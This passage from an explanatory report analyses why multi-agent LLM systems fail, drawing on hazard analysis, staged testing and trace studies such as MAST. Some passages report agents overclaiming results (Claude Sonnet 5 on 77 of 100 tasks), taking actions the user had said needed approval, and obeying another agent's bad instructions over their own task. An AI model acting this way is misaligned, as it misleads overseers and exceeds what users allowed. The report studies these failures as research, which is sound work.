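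Prices grow without limit if the product of the two multipliers is above 1, stay the same if it is exactly 1, and shrink towards zero if it is below 1. If both sellers had used profnath's rule, their prices would have fallen by about 0.3% a day. With a rival that always charged 0.2% more than profnath, the same rule would have made prices rise forever, so testing profnath's program alone could not have shown whether prices would rise or fall.

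Rising 27% a day, bordeebook's price would take 51 days to climb from $134.97 to its peak, so people at both companies had plenty of time to step in. If the programs had repriced every minute, the same climb would have taken less than an hour.

The sellers' programs were simple formulas, not AI agents. A language model might have recognised that no biology book is worth a million dollars. But engineers could calculate what the formulas would do together, and that calculation is much harder when each rule is a language model's response to a long prompt.

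### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes through a system part by part. Its table lists each possible failure, its effect, how somebody would notice it, and the controls for it. Teams often score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection to decide which to address first.

An FMEA of bordeebook's pricing program might look like this:

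| Part | Possible failure | Effect | How to detect it | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price reader | Reads the price of another edition | Price follows the wrong book | Compare the edition numbers | Reject mismatches |
| Pricing rule | Somebody enters the wrong multiplier | Price is too high or too low | Compare with the approved value | Second person approves changes |
| Upload to Amazon | Update does not arrive | Old price stays online | Compare the listing with the intended price | Retry, then alert staff |
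| Final price | Price exceeds what any buyer would pay | No sales | Compare with past sales | Maximum price |

The first three failures are realistic, but none of them happened. An analyst might find the fourth by asking what the program would do if the rival's price were absurd, and a maximum price would then have prevented the spiral. The analyst would probably have listed the cause as bad data from a competitor, but the competitor's price was bordeebook's own earlier price multiplied by 0.9983.

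Pan and colleagues adapt FMEA to AI by adding levels above the individual component, so that an analyst also considers failures in an agent's working loop, in its conduct, and in the network of agents or its governance. The network level includes structures that amplify errors, and they suggest a circuit breaker as one control. An analyst using this version has a place to record the price spiral, but still has to think of the loop between the sellers.

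### System-theoretic process analysis

Analysts using system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method developed at MIT, start from unwanted outcomes and work out how the system could fail to prevent them. According to the trade magazine *Control*, Leveson said that accidents increasingly occur even though nothing has failed, and that engineers should therefore treat safety as a control problem. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes the method as a sequence of four steps.

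The analyst first identifies the losses to avoid and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. The bookseller could lose sales, or a buyer could overpay by mistake. The hazard is a listed price far above what the book is worth.

The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. In this case, it includes two pricing programs, the staff of each seller, and Amazon. Each program controls one price and observes the other, so the structure contains a loop in which bordeebook's and profnath's prices affect each other. Neither program receives information about sales or the book's cost, and nothing alerts the staff to a strange price.

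Next, the analyst looks for control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances, whether because a controller takes them, fails to take them, takes them at the wrong time, or continues them for too long. Raising the price is unsafe when the rival's price has risen only in response to bordeebook's last increase. The staff create a hazard by leaving the program running or by stopping it too late. Applying the multiplier is harmless on the first day but becomes unsafe if it continues for weeks.

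Finally, the analyst explains how each unsafe action could happen. Bordeebook's program treats the rival's price as evidence of what the book is worth. That assumption fails when the rival is copying bordeebook, even though both programs read and calculate every price correctly. The analyst could therefore require the program to have a maximum price based on past sales, or to stop and alert a person after several increases without a sale. If the spiral had started at $134.97, a limit of $1,000 would have stopped it on the ninth day.

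An analyst using STPA finds the loop by tracing where each controller gets its information. STPA does not show how fast prices will rise, which requires multiplying together the multipliers in the two pricing rules. But the analyst can see that a limit is necessary without knowing the exact multipliers, and bordeebook's engineers would not have known profnath's.

FMEA may still be better at finding ordinary faults, such as reading the wrong edition, and the two methods can lead to the same control, as with the maximum price. Knowing the cause in an example also makes the search look easier than it would have been beforehand. To judge which method finds more, separate teams would each have to use one of them on systems whose faults they did not know, and record the hours they spent.

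Some engineers have begun to apply STPA to systems built on language models. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies it to tools that use a language model to help with safety analysis. The paper treats the model, the layer that validates its output, the software that runs votes, the gate for exporting results and the engineer on call as controllers in one system. This shows that STPA can cover a language model together with the software and people around it. However, the developers were analysing a type of tool they had built themselves, which is easier to analyse than a group of agents with different owners.

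STPA takes a lot of skilled work, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* identifies cost as the main obstacle to wider use. Language models could help by drafting hazards and tracking which requirement addresses which hazard, as *An LLM-Integrated Framework* proposes. But the model may share blind spots with the agents it helps to analyse.

### Testing whole systems in stages

Testing can reveal interactions that analysts did not think of. For organisations that control all their agents, Reid and colleagues (2025) recommend testing in four stages: simplified simulations, an isolated copy of realistic conditions, a small pilot under close supervision, and full deployment with monitoring. Failures should appear early, while they do little harm and can be reversed. If results from a later stage contradict those from an earlier one, the testers investigate before continuing.

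Reid and colleagues put most weight on simulation before deployment, because an agent may behave differently after several rounds of messages than it did at the start. Testers place the real agents, with their prompts, tools and safeguards, in an artificial environment. They can add agents until the group's behavior suddenly changes, or reword a prompt slightly to see whether the outcome stays the same.

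Rare failures may not appear even in many repeated runs, so testers try to provoke them, a practice called red teaming. They may disable a tool, withhold information from one agent, give two agents contradictory goals, or insert an agent that malfunctions. Reid and colleagues recommend that the red team be independent of the developers, who are under pressure to meet deadlines. They also recommend comparing the multi-agent system with a single agent to find out whether dividing the work helped.

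The tests cover six kinds of failure:

- An error in one agent spreads to others.
- Agents misread or lose messages, or get stuck in endless conversations.
- Agents built on similar models share a weakness.
- Agents agree with one another's mistakes.
- An agent wrongly assumes what another knows or intends.
- Agents pursue separate goals that make sense individually but produce a bad result together.

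The book prices are an example of the last kind. A simulation would have exposed the spiral within days of simulated time, but only if it included a rival that responded to price changes. Against a rival with a fixed price of $100, bordeebook's program would have charged $127.06 every day and passed the test.

Reid and colleagues acknowledge that such omissions limit what a simulation can prove. Its measurements may not reflect what the testers care about. For example, the number of messages in which agents agree may be a poor measure of how well they coordinate. The results may also not carry over to the real system. Short tests miss behavior that develops as agents adapt to one another, and tests with only a few tools can hide an agent's inability to choose among many. Greater realism doesn't fully solve this, because a detailed simulation is harder to match to a particular deployment.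 Even a successful pilot can mislead if people supervise it more closely than they will supervise the final system.

Test records also need careful reading, because an agent's account of its reasoning may not match the process that produced its action. Testers often use another language model to read long transcripts. Reid and colleagues recommend checking that model's judgments against those of human readers, and repeating the check whenever the system changes.

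To allow for the difference between simulation and reality, they suggest a safety factor:

estimated failure rate in use = failure rate in simulation × n

If agents fail in 0.5% of simulated runs and testers choose a factor of n = 4, the testers should plan for failures in 2% of real runs. Testers choose n by judgment, using a larger value when they trust the simulation less. The factor doesn't help with a failure that never appears in the simulation, because multiplying zero by n still gives zero. After 300 independent runs without a failure, testers can say with about 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but only under the conditions they simulated.

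### Who can act

These methods are most useful when somebody can inspect and change the whole system. Reid and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish three levels of governance. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations run their own agents under shared rules, which they agree among themselves or accept from an intermediary such as a marketplace. In an open environment, no central authority governs the interaction, and agents may deal with agents they have never encountered.

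If one company had run both pricing programs, it could have multiplied the two numbers and changed either rule. The actual situation was closer to federated governance, since each seller could limit its own price but only Amazon could require every seller to have a limit. If the sellers had used unconnected websites, each could still have protected itself, but any wider solution would have depended on voluntary standards and shared public infrastructure.

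The price spiral was easy to stop because either seller could break the loop alone. Stopping other failures requires cooperation. If many companies' agents overload a shared service, one company gains little by holding back its own agents, since others may use the capacity it frees. Reid and colleagues conclude that a single organisation has less control at each successive level. They describe possible controls and who could apply them, but do not prescribe a particular set.

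A company can also misjudge its own level. It may control every agent in its customer service system and still have to deal with an outside agent when a customer sends one to negotiate a refund. Tests designed for human customers would then no longer cover how people use the system.

### What the analyst leaves out

System-level methods can find only the interactions that an analyst or test includes. If bordeebook's engineers had drawn the rival's price as an outside input called "the market", their STPA would not have shown the loop between the two sellers' prices.

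Better diagrams may make such omissions easier to spot. Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning* describes Agentology, a notation developed by researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in Germany. One type of diagram shows how agents, people and their environment are connected, and another shows how the process develops over time. The researchers use them to trace patterns such as agents reinforcing one another's limited information. They apply the notation to two constructed scenarios, an electricity grid and a welfare system. Such a diagram could show the loop between the booksellers, but we would still need the multipliers to work out whether prices will rise or fall.

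Agents make a complete diagram harder to draw because they can create new connections while they work. An agent may start another agent, or two agents may influence each other through a file that neither was supposed to use for messages. Engineers can use software permissions to restrict which agents can start others and which files they can share. This keeps the running system close to the diagram the engineers analyzed, but makes it less flexible.

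There is little evidence that these methods prevent failures in real groups of agents. Reid and colleagues (2025) describe risk assessment for such groups as a young field without mature standards, and in their 2026 report they acknowledge gaps in the evidence on how the systems fail. A useful test would be to record analysts' predictions of failures before a system goes into service, then compare them with the failures that occur.

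## Records of failed runs: what goes wrong in agent teams

Records of actual runs add to hazard analysis by showing which failures have happened, not just which could. A trace is the step-by-step record of a run, with the agents' messages, tool calls and results. The best-known collection of traces comes from the University of California, Berkeley. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,642 traces from seven open-source systems and sorts the failures into 14 types, or modes, in a catalogue called the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

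Most of the failures they found were mundane. Agents repeated finished work, ignored instructions, stopped at the wrong moment or failed to check the result. Most of these failures could also occur with a single agent, but how developers had organised a team strongly affected which ones occurred.

### Building the catalogue

Six experts began by reading 150 traces from five of the systems. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. They started without a list of failures, noted what went wrong, grouped similar problems, and continued until they found nothing new in further traces.

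The next question was whether different people would apply the list in the same way. Three experts separately labelled five traces, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions, and they went through this process three times. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the annotators agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. The experts reached 0.88 in the final rounds, after several hours of discussing what the labels should mean. They reached 0.79 on two systems and two benchmarks that were not used to build the list.

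OpenAI's o1 language model then labelled the full collection at an average cost of $1.80 a trace. It agreed with the experts on 94% of decisions, but chance alone would produce about 74% agreement because most failure modes are absent from most traces. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77. The model missed 23% of the failures the experts had marked, and the experts had not marked 17% of the failures it reported. People also labelled failure modes in 210 of the traces, but the overall figures come mainly from the model's labels.

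The systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. These rates can't be used to rank the systems because they didn't all run on the same benchmarks. Some of the tasks were easy, such as writing a Tic-Tac-Toe or Sudoku program, for which many solutions exist online.

### The 14 failure modes

Cemri and colleagues divide the failure modes into three groups. In the final version of the paper, system design accounts for about 44% of the labelled failures, misalignment between agents for 32%, and verification for 24%. The often-quoted figures of 42%, 37% and 21% come from an earlier version. These are shares of the failures, not of the runs, and one run can contain several failures.

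The last column below uses MAST's definitions to separate failure modes that need a second agent from those that don't, a distinction MAST does not make.

| Group | Failure mode | Share of failures | Needs a second agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeats finished steps | 15.7% | No |
| System design | Does not recognise when to stop | 12.4% | Sometimes |
| System design | Disobeys the task specification | 11.8% | No |
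| System design | Loses conversation history | 2.8% | No |
| System design | Disobeys its role | 1.5% | Yes |
| Misalignment | Acts differently from its own reasoning | 13.2% | No |
| Misalignment | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% | No |
| Misalignment | Fails to ask for clarification | 6.8% | Sometimes |
| Misalignment | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% | Sometimes |
| Misalignment | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% | Yes |
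| Misalignment | Withholds information | 0.85% | Yes |
| Verification | Checks incorrectly | 9.1% | Sometimes |
| Verification | Checks too little or not at all | 8.2% | Sometimes |
| Verification | Stops too early | 6.2% | Sometimes |

By this count, about 4% of the failures need a second agent, 51% can occur in an agent working alone, and the other 45% could be of either kind. For instance, an agent that fails to ask for clarification may have needed to ask the user or another agent.

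The shares also depend on which systems supplied the traces. Three of the seven (ChatDev, MetaGPT and AG2) supplied 83% of them, so a different mix could have produced quite different shares.

### The Phone Agent

One of the rarest modes provides the clearest example of a failure between agents. Cemri and colleagues built a team of agents for AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday services such as email and a music player. Each agent handles one service and has that service's documentation, while a supervisor holds the user's passwords and contact details.

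In one run, the Phone Agent had the login requirements, including the username format, but did not pass them on, and the supervisor did not ask for them. The supervisor kept supplying a username in the wrong format, so the logins kept failing and the task failed.

Dividing the work created this gap, because no agent had both the documentation and the credentials. An engineer could still fix it much like the Sydney booking, by using a login request that has a username field and states the required format. A test of the Phone Agent alone might even have caught the fault, if it had included a badly formatted username and checked whether the agent explained the problem.

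Cemri and colleagues are less optimistic about such repairs. They point out that these agents could already write anything to each other in plain language, and still left out what the other agent needed. They think agents are poor at working out what others don't know, and that a standard message format won't fix that. Their argument is most convincing when nobody could have predicted the missing item, since a standard format only has fields for what its designer thought of.

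The software engineer Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, considers the difficulty of these inter-agent failures the study's most important finding. However, in 64% of the failures in the misalignment group, an agent acted against its own reasoning or drifted off the task, which can also happen when an agent works alone.

### Symptoms and causes

The 4% figure is a rough guide at best, because the labels describe what a reader can see in a trace, not what caused the failure. In one run of HyperAgent, a team of agents that fixes software bugs, the Navigator agent worked out the cause of a bug and how to repair it. It sent only the location of the code to the planner, which directs the other agents, and the planner started investigating again. This failure is labeled a mismatch between reasoning and action, which can occur in a single agent, but here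 one agent didn't pass its solution to another.

Other failures would look the same with a single agent. In a word problem about an aquarium, an agent treated 20 fish as $20 worth of fish and reported the wrong total. This failure is labeled a lack of verification, though it began with one agent's arithmetic error.

Even a failure that needs two agents may come from a weakness in one of them. One agent calculated that a painter needed 14 more hours to finish a building, then received another agent's solution with the correct answer, 49. The first agent confirmed each step of that solution but claimed it contained a calculation error, which it did not, and kept its own answer. Engineers could have found this weakness by giving the agent a correct solution to check.

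A study of a single agent confirms that most of the catalogue is not specific to teams. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applies MAST to 310 runs of an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems. With the Kimi-K2 model, the agent acted against its own reasoning in 92% of failed runs. MAST puts this failure in its "misalignment between agents" group, but here it occurred with only one agent. Some of the researchers had also worked on MAST, so the study is not an independent replication.

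Cemri and colleagues did not give the same tasks to a single agent with the same model and tools, so we cannot tell from their collection how much the team itself contributed to the failures. They do cite research that found little advantage for teams over single agents. The collection also consists of benchmark tasks, which involve no customers who change their minds and no agents from rival companies, so it could not include a case such as two pricing programs driving each other's prices up. Commercial systems are mostly missing too. The researchers tried the commercial agent Manus, which solved 60% of one set of programming tasks, but they could not get the full traces needed to analyse its failures.

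### One model in two teams

Some of the data come close to an experiment that changes only how the agents are connected. Cemri and colleagues ran one model, Qwen2.5-Coder, in two teams that write software. ChatDev imitates a company in which a CEO, a CTO, a programmer, a reviewer and a tester discuss the work in pairs. MetaGPT is more like an assembly line, with written procedures for each role. Each team produced 100 traces on the same set of programming tasks.

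| Failure mode | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats finished steps | 96 | 35 |
| Does not recognise when to stop | 94 | 3 |
| Stops too early | 1 | 47 |
| Checks too little or not at all | 16 | 51 |

With the same model, ChatDev rarely recognised that it had finished, and MetaGPT often stopped too early. With GPT-4o, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer system design and misalignment failures than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many verification failures. Cemri and colleagues suggest that MetaGPT's procedures keep agents to the specification, while ChatDev's separate testing and review phases catch more mistakes.

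Nobody could have predicted these differences by testing the model alone, so they support the case for testing whole systems. Topology may not be the cause, because the prompts and roles also differed. The differences seem manageable with ordinary engineering, since deciding when a process should end is a familiar design problem, and a developer who saw the two columns would know which rule to change first.

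### Repairing ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues used their catalogue of failures to repair ChatDev. In some runs, the agent acting as chief product officer ended its discussion with the CEO agent before the two had dealt with all the requirements. For the first repair, the researchers rewrote the role descriptions so that only the senior agent could end a conversation, and told the reviewing agents to look for unusual cases.

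The second repair changed the workflow. ChatDev's reviewers had often made superficial checks, such as whether the code would compile. One chess program passed review although no agent had tested it against the rules of chess. The researchers added a check against the high-level objective. They also let work go back for revision until the CTO agent confirmed that it satisfied all the reviews, up to a maximum number of rounds.

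ChatDev originally succeeded on 8 of 32 programming tasks (25.0%). It succeeded on 11 (34.4%) with the new role descriptions and 13 (40.6%) with the new workflow. The gains, which the paper reports as 9.4% and 15.6%, are in percentage points.

These results from simple changes are encouraging, but the sample is small. At best, the totals mean that the new workflow fixed five tasks and broke none. If the change had no real effect, each of those five tasks would be equally likely to get better or worse, and all five would move in the same direction one time in 16. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, ChatDev's score rose only from 89.6% to 90.3% and 91.5%.

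Two better-tested repairs were made to AG2, a framework for building agent teams, and evaluated on 200 mathematics problems with six repetitions. With GPT-4, a clearer prompt that included a verification step raised accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%. Splitting the work among a problem solver, a coder and a verifier gave 85.5%, which was not reliably better than the original. With GPT-4o, each change raised accuracy by four to five points. A redesign that works for one model may do little for another, so engineers would need to test it again after a model update.

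After the repairs, ChatDev still failed on 19 of the 32 tasks, which ranged from a chess game to a body mass index calculator. Cemri and colleagues conclude that reliable teams will need deeper changes, such as stronger verification, standard communication protocols and better memory management. These are engineering measures too. Two quick repairs were not enough, but the researchers did not continue the cycle of diagnosis and repair to see where the gains would stop. Sebin and colleagues mention improvements of up to 53% from more thorough changes, such as a program that enforces the conditions for ending a run, but they do not describe the test.

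Judging a repair also requires a better measure than a drop in the number of failure labels. Based on the drop in labels, Cemri and colleagues judged the reorganised team more effective than the new prompt in both ChatDev and AG2. Yet with both models, AG2 solved at least as many problems with the new prompt. Successful runs also contain failures. The annotator found incorrect verification in 20% of ChatDev's successful runs and 25% of its failed ones.

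The paper describes withheld information as far more dangerous, because it appeared only in failed runs. The rates were 5.0% in ChatDev and 5.6% in MetaGPT, consistent with one failed run in 20 and one in 18, too few to establish which failures are fatal.

### One catalogue or many

Engineers can reuse a fixed list of failures only if new systems fail in similar ways. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on the limitations of agents and found that MAST's groups overlapped with categories from other research. This overlap is weaker evidence of similar failures than it seems, because the review based its own categories partly on MAST's. Only two of the 27 papers focused mainly on coordination between agents.

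Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), some of whom helped create MAST, now argue in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* that each system needs its own list of failures. Their method, AdaMAST, uses language models to read a system's traces and write the list. They made lists for six domains and, for each pair of lists, divided the number of shared entries by the number of distinct entries in the two combined. The average was 0.14, about what two lists of 20 failures would score if they shared five.

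Low overlap does not mean that most failures are new in kind. AdaMAST deliberately includes failures specific to each domain, such as choosing the wrong algorithm in a programming contest, and these were bound to differ. It also records failures specific to each role, and found 13 in a team with distinct roles but none in a simpler system with one solver and one verifier. An organisation that adds specialised agents should therefore expect its list of possible failures to grow.

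MAST, the older catalogue, remained useful in practice. An agent working alone on a set of programming tasks solved 70% of them when it reviewed its work using AdaMAST's list, 68% when it used MAST, and 60% when it wrote free-form criticism.

### Would better models be enough?

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models won't eliminate the failures in MAST. They cite Perrow and research on high-reliability organisations to argue that a group of capable individuals can still fail if it is poorly organised. Their traces can't show whether they are right, because they come from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since surpassed.

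Even within this collection, the number of failures depended heavily on the model. Across 200 runs in ChatDev and MetaGPT, the annotator found 1,381 failures with CodeLlama, a small model from 2023, and 506 with Qwen2.5-Coder, a better model, which is 63% fewer. Cases of ignoring another agent's input, a failure that can only happen in a team, fell from 82 to 14. CodeLlama's many failures probably also strongly influence the overall shares in MAST.

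The study of the agent that diagnoses computer faults comes closest to a replication on newer models. Sebin and colleagues counted an average of 5.3 kinds of failure per failed run with GPT-OSS-120B, 4.7 with Kimi-K2 and 2.6 with Gemini-3-Flash, the most accurate of the three. GPT-OSS-120B lost track of the conversation in 24% of runs, and Gemini-3-Flash in none.

Poor checking was more persistent. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives MAST results for the same three models, probably from the same runs. With Gemini, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Repeated steps were common in both failed and successful runs, which makes sense because an agent must query a system several times to see whether it is recovering. Sebin and colleagues recommend that developers not let the agent decide whether it has succeeded. The software around it can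 require evidence, such as a cleared alert, before the run ends.

Newer single agents still have this weakness. According to *Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026), GPT-5.5 tends to finish plausible work before verifying exact names and hard constraints. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 overclaimed on 77 of 100 research tasks. Research is much harder than writing a Sudoku program, so this doesn't mean that models have become worse at checking.

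Newer models also remain inconsistent. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of a set of general tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 91.3% of the tasks at least once, but only 75.2% on all three attempts. The figures for Opus 4.6 were 80.8% and 70.8%, so the gap widened from 10.0 to 16.1 points. With such a gap, one successful test is poor evidence that the next run will succeed.

A more capable model may do worse in some teams. Meiklejohn describes an experiment in which researchers told one agent to accept another's instructions without question. GPT-5 scored 6.3% for robustness under this fault and the older DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%, apparently because GPT-5 followed the bad instruction more faithfully. The fault was artificial, but the result shows that obedience that is useful in a single agent can be harmful in a team.

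None of these studies applies MAST to a team built on the leading models of 2026, so the conjecture is still untested where it matters most. Better models remove some failures, especially lost context, but the evidence suggests that developers shouldn't wait for them to fix verification.

### When agents debate

MAST covers teams that mostly divide up work. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies teams that discuss the same question until they agree. Three, five or seven agents first answered separately, then saw one another's answers, explanations and stated confidence. They could revise their own for up to five rounds in most tasks. The tasks included medical and financial questions, ethical judgments and programming. The agents ran on open-weight models with between 3 billion and 120 billion parameters, not on the leading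 commercial ones.

Of 7,300 debates, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of these lasted more than one round. A language model summarised each of those 3,211 debates and suggested labels, which the researchers grouped under six headings. A debate can have several labels.

| Kind of failure | Share of the 3,211 failed debates |
|---|---|
| Recovery: the group does not correct an error | 95% |
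| Consensus: the group agrees too early or keeps changing its answer | 83% |
| Coordination: roles or a moderator make matters worse | 53% |
| Evidence: agents misuse or ignore sources and tools | 45% |
| Reasoning: agents misunderstand the task or draw a false conclusion | 43% |
| Communication: agents do not share or challenge information well | 14% |

The first figure is high partly by definition, because any debate that ends with a wrong answer after an agent has objected counts as a failure to recover. "Poor information sharing" appeared in only 29 debates, less than 1%. Withheld information was just as rare in MAST, although agents in a debate have less to withhold because they all see one another's answers.

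To see which failures matter, Pitre and colleagues compared failed debates with 500 that ended correctly. At least one error appeared in 91% of the successful debates, and reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. But a wrong interpretation of the question persisted despite attempts to correct it in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones, and the agents agreed too early in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. The true gaps may be smaller, because the model labelled the failed debates using a prompt that assumed a failure, but labelled the successful ones without knowing the outcome.

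These failures look more structural than most of those in MAST, since premature agreement requires more than one agent. But the paper's figures show that discussion usually helped. The majority was right in 38.7% of debates before the agents saw each other's answers, and the final answer was right in 55.8%. Discussion helped in five of the six datasets with reported figures, and the gain was largest on medical questions.

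Ethical judgments were the exception, with the initial majority right in 70.5% of cases and the final answer right in 61.5%. Exchanging messages made the same agents less accurate. This before-and-after comparison is better evidence of a structural failure than a label on a trace, although it doesn't show how well one agent would have done with the same time to reconsider.

Larger groups were also more likely to override a correct minority, which happened in 11.4% of debates with three agents and 17.7% with seven. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures overall, but letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate on two sets of factual questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. This fits the theorem of Ao and colleagues that new information can raise the limit on a team's performance when more discussion of the same information can't.

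Pitre and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that their list is nearly complete. Three people each described what had gone wrong in 200 failed debates without seeing the list, and 93% of the errors they identified matched one of its detailed labels. In random samples from the researchers' collection, 50 debates contained all six main kinds of failure and 81% of the detailed labels, and 500 debates contained 95% of the detailed labels. The main headings were fixed in advance, so only the results for the detailed labels test the list's completeness. Those results suggest that more debates of this sort would reveal few new problems. Pitre and colleagues acknowledge that the labels don't cover teams that work through shared files or on long projects.

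### Warnings before the final answer

A catalogue of failures is more useful if software can detect them early enough to prevent them. Pitre and colleagues trained a program to predict, one round ahead, whether one of three problems would start. It used only the pattern of the agents' answers and stated confidence, such as how many agents had changed their answers, and not the text of their messages. They tested it on 304 debates, half of which ended with the correct answer.

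| Problem | Share of cases caught in advance | Share of warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing too early | 69% | 60% |
| Leaving a disagreement unresolved | 70% | 52% |
| Not recovering after an agent answers "unknown" | 74% | 88% |

The paper's introduction overstates these results by describing the share of cases caught as very high. A simple rule that warned whenever the agents disagreed caught 97% of the cases of early agreement, but more than half of its warnings were false. The program was more selective, and its warnings were most reliable for the third problem, where an agent's "unknown" is already an obvious sign of trouble.

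The labels treated as correct in this test were somewhat uncertain. When a model labelled the debates for early agreement twice, its labels matched in only 81% of cases. Pitre and colleagues suggest responding to a warning by checking the evidence or asking the agents to reconsider the question, but they did not test whether this improves the answers.

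## Controlled experiments on how agent teams are organised

Traces show what went wrong in a team, but not whether one agent would have done better on the same task. To find out, researchers give the same tasks to the same model with the same tools, and change only how many agents there are, who can send messages to whom, or who checks the work. If the failure rate changes, the change in organisation caused it.

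Controlled experiments have found that the way a team is organised can greatly improve or worsen its results. In one experiment, a team with an orchestrator raised the success rate on financial questions from 35% to 63%, but the same kind of team halved the success rate on a crafting game. In another, extra levels of supervisors helped office agents finish more of their work, but the agents also took far more actions that the user had said needed approval.

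### Why the budget has to match

Suppose an agent solves half of a set of programming tasks, and a test program can recognise a correct solution. If three such agents work separately and err independently, at least one of them succeeds on 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the tasks. One agent making three independent attempts would also reach 87.5%, so the team's gain over a single attempt comes from tripling the computation, not from teamwork.

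Researchers therefore try to match the budget, which they usually count in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. They can give every system the same total, so that the tokens a team uses for messages are unavailable for reasoning. Or they can let each design use what it needs and report the amount beside the result. The systems also need the same outside information, as Ao and colleagues argued.

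*PublicAgent* (Montazeri, Feng and Sha, 2025) removed specialised agents from a pipeline that answers questions using public data. Removing either the agent that finds datasets or the one that analyses them often made the system fail completely. This shows that both steps matter, but not that they need separate agents, since one agent could do both.

### Gains and losses by task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

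- Independent: three agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- Centralised: an orchestrator directs three workers and checks their results.
- Decentralised: three agents debate for three rounds.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs workers who can also message one another.

To measure how a team changes the error rate, they divide the team's error rate by the single agent's:

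error amplification = E(team) / E(single), where E = 1 − success rate

A value above 1 means the team fails more often than the single agent. The table shows success rates averaged over the models and the error amplification calculated from those rates.

| Tasks | Single agent | Centralised team | Independent team | Amplification, centralised | Amplification, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
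| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 21% | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 56% | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% | 44% | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% | 1.7 | 1.9 |

The financial questions divide easily into parts. One agent could read regulatory news, another could search company filings, and a third could assess a company's operations before the orchestrator combined the findings. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent and an inventory check to another, although every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did necessary work.

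Debate was the best arrangement for web research and office tasks, but it beat the single agent by only three or four percentage points. Across all tasks and teams, the average change from using a team was close to zero.

### What the amplification figures mean

Kim and colleagues also report much larger error amplification figures of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised. These figures do not mean that an independent team fails 17 times as often as a single agent. A single agent failed on 43% of the Minecraft tasks, so even a team that failed every time would fail only 2.3 times as often.

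The larger figures come from a separate measure, which the paper describes as the extra computation that coordination failures cause, estimated from the tokens in the traces. This measure is hard to interpret because it is highest for independent agents, which exchange no messages and have no recorded coordination failures. It had no significant effect on success once the analysis controlled for other features of the teams.

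Agents in centralised teams failed to take account of something established earlier at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for the single-agent baseline. An orchestrator that reviews all the results can apparently catch many of these omissions. Hybrid teams had the most coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicts over who does what, at 12.4% compared with 1.8% for centralised teams. The extra channels between workers gave agents more opportunities to misunderstand each other.

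The budgets may have been less equal than the paper suggests. Kim and colleagues say that every system had the same average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens. But according to their appendix, a single agent could take up to 10 steps, while the three workers in a centralised team could take up to 45 in total. Centralised teams also had almost the same average success rate as single agents, but only about a third as many successes per thousand tokens. This implies that they used about three times as many tokens, perhaps because the budget left out messages and repeated reading. Extra computation may therefore explain part of the gain on financial questions, but it can't explain the losses in Minecraft.

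Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. This rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task set that they checked on software repair and command-line tasks. However, the estimated decline in the benefit of teams was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for the small number of task sets, which was six. The Minecraft tasks were above the threshold but also strictly sequential, so either feature could explain why teams did worse on them.

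If the threshold is real, teams will become less useful for existing tasks as models improve, though people may assign harder ones. Newer models could still benefit from teams on tasks they often failed alone. On web research, the best team raised Gemini 3.0 Pro's success rate from 36% to 50%, but GPT-5.2's only from 45% to 48%.

The best team size also varied. In teams of up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while decentralised teams using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studied teams that develop applications and found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, though total token use kept rising in larger teams. Token use does not measure quality, so teams of eight did not necessarily write the best software.

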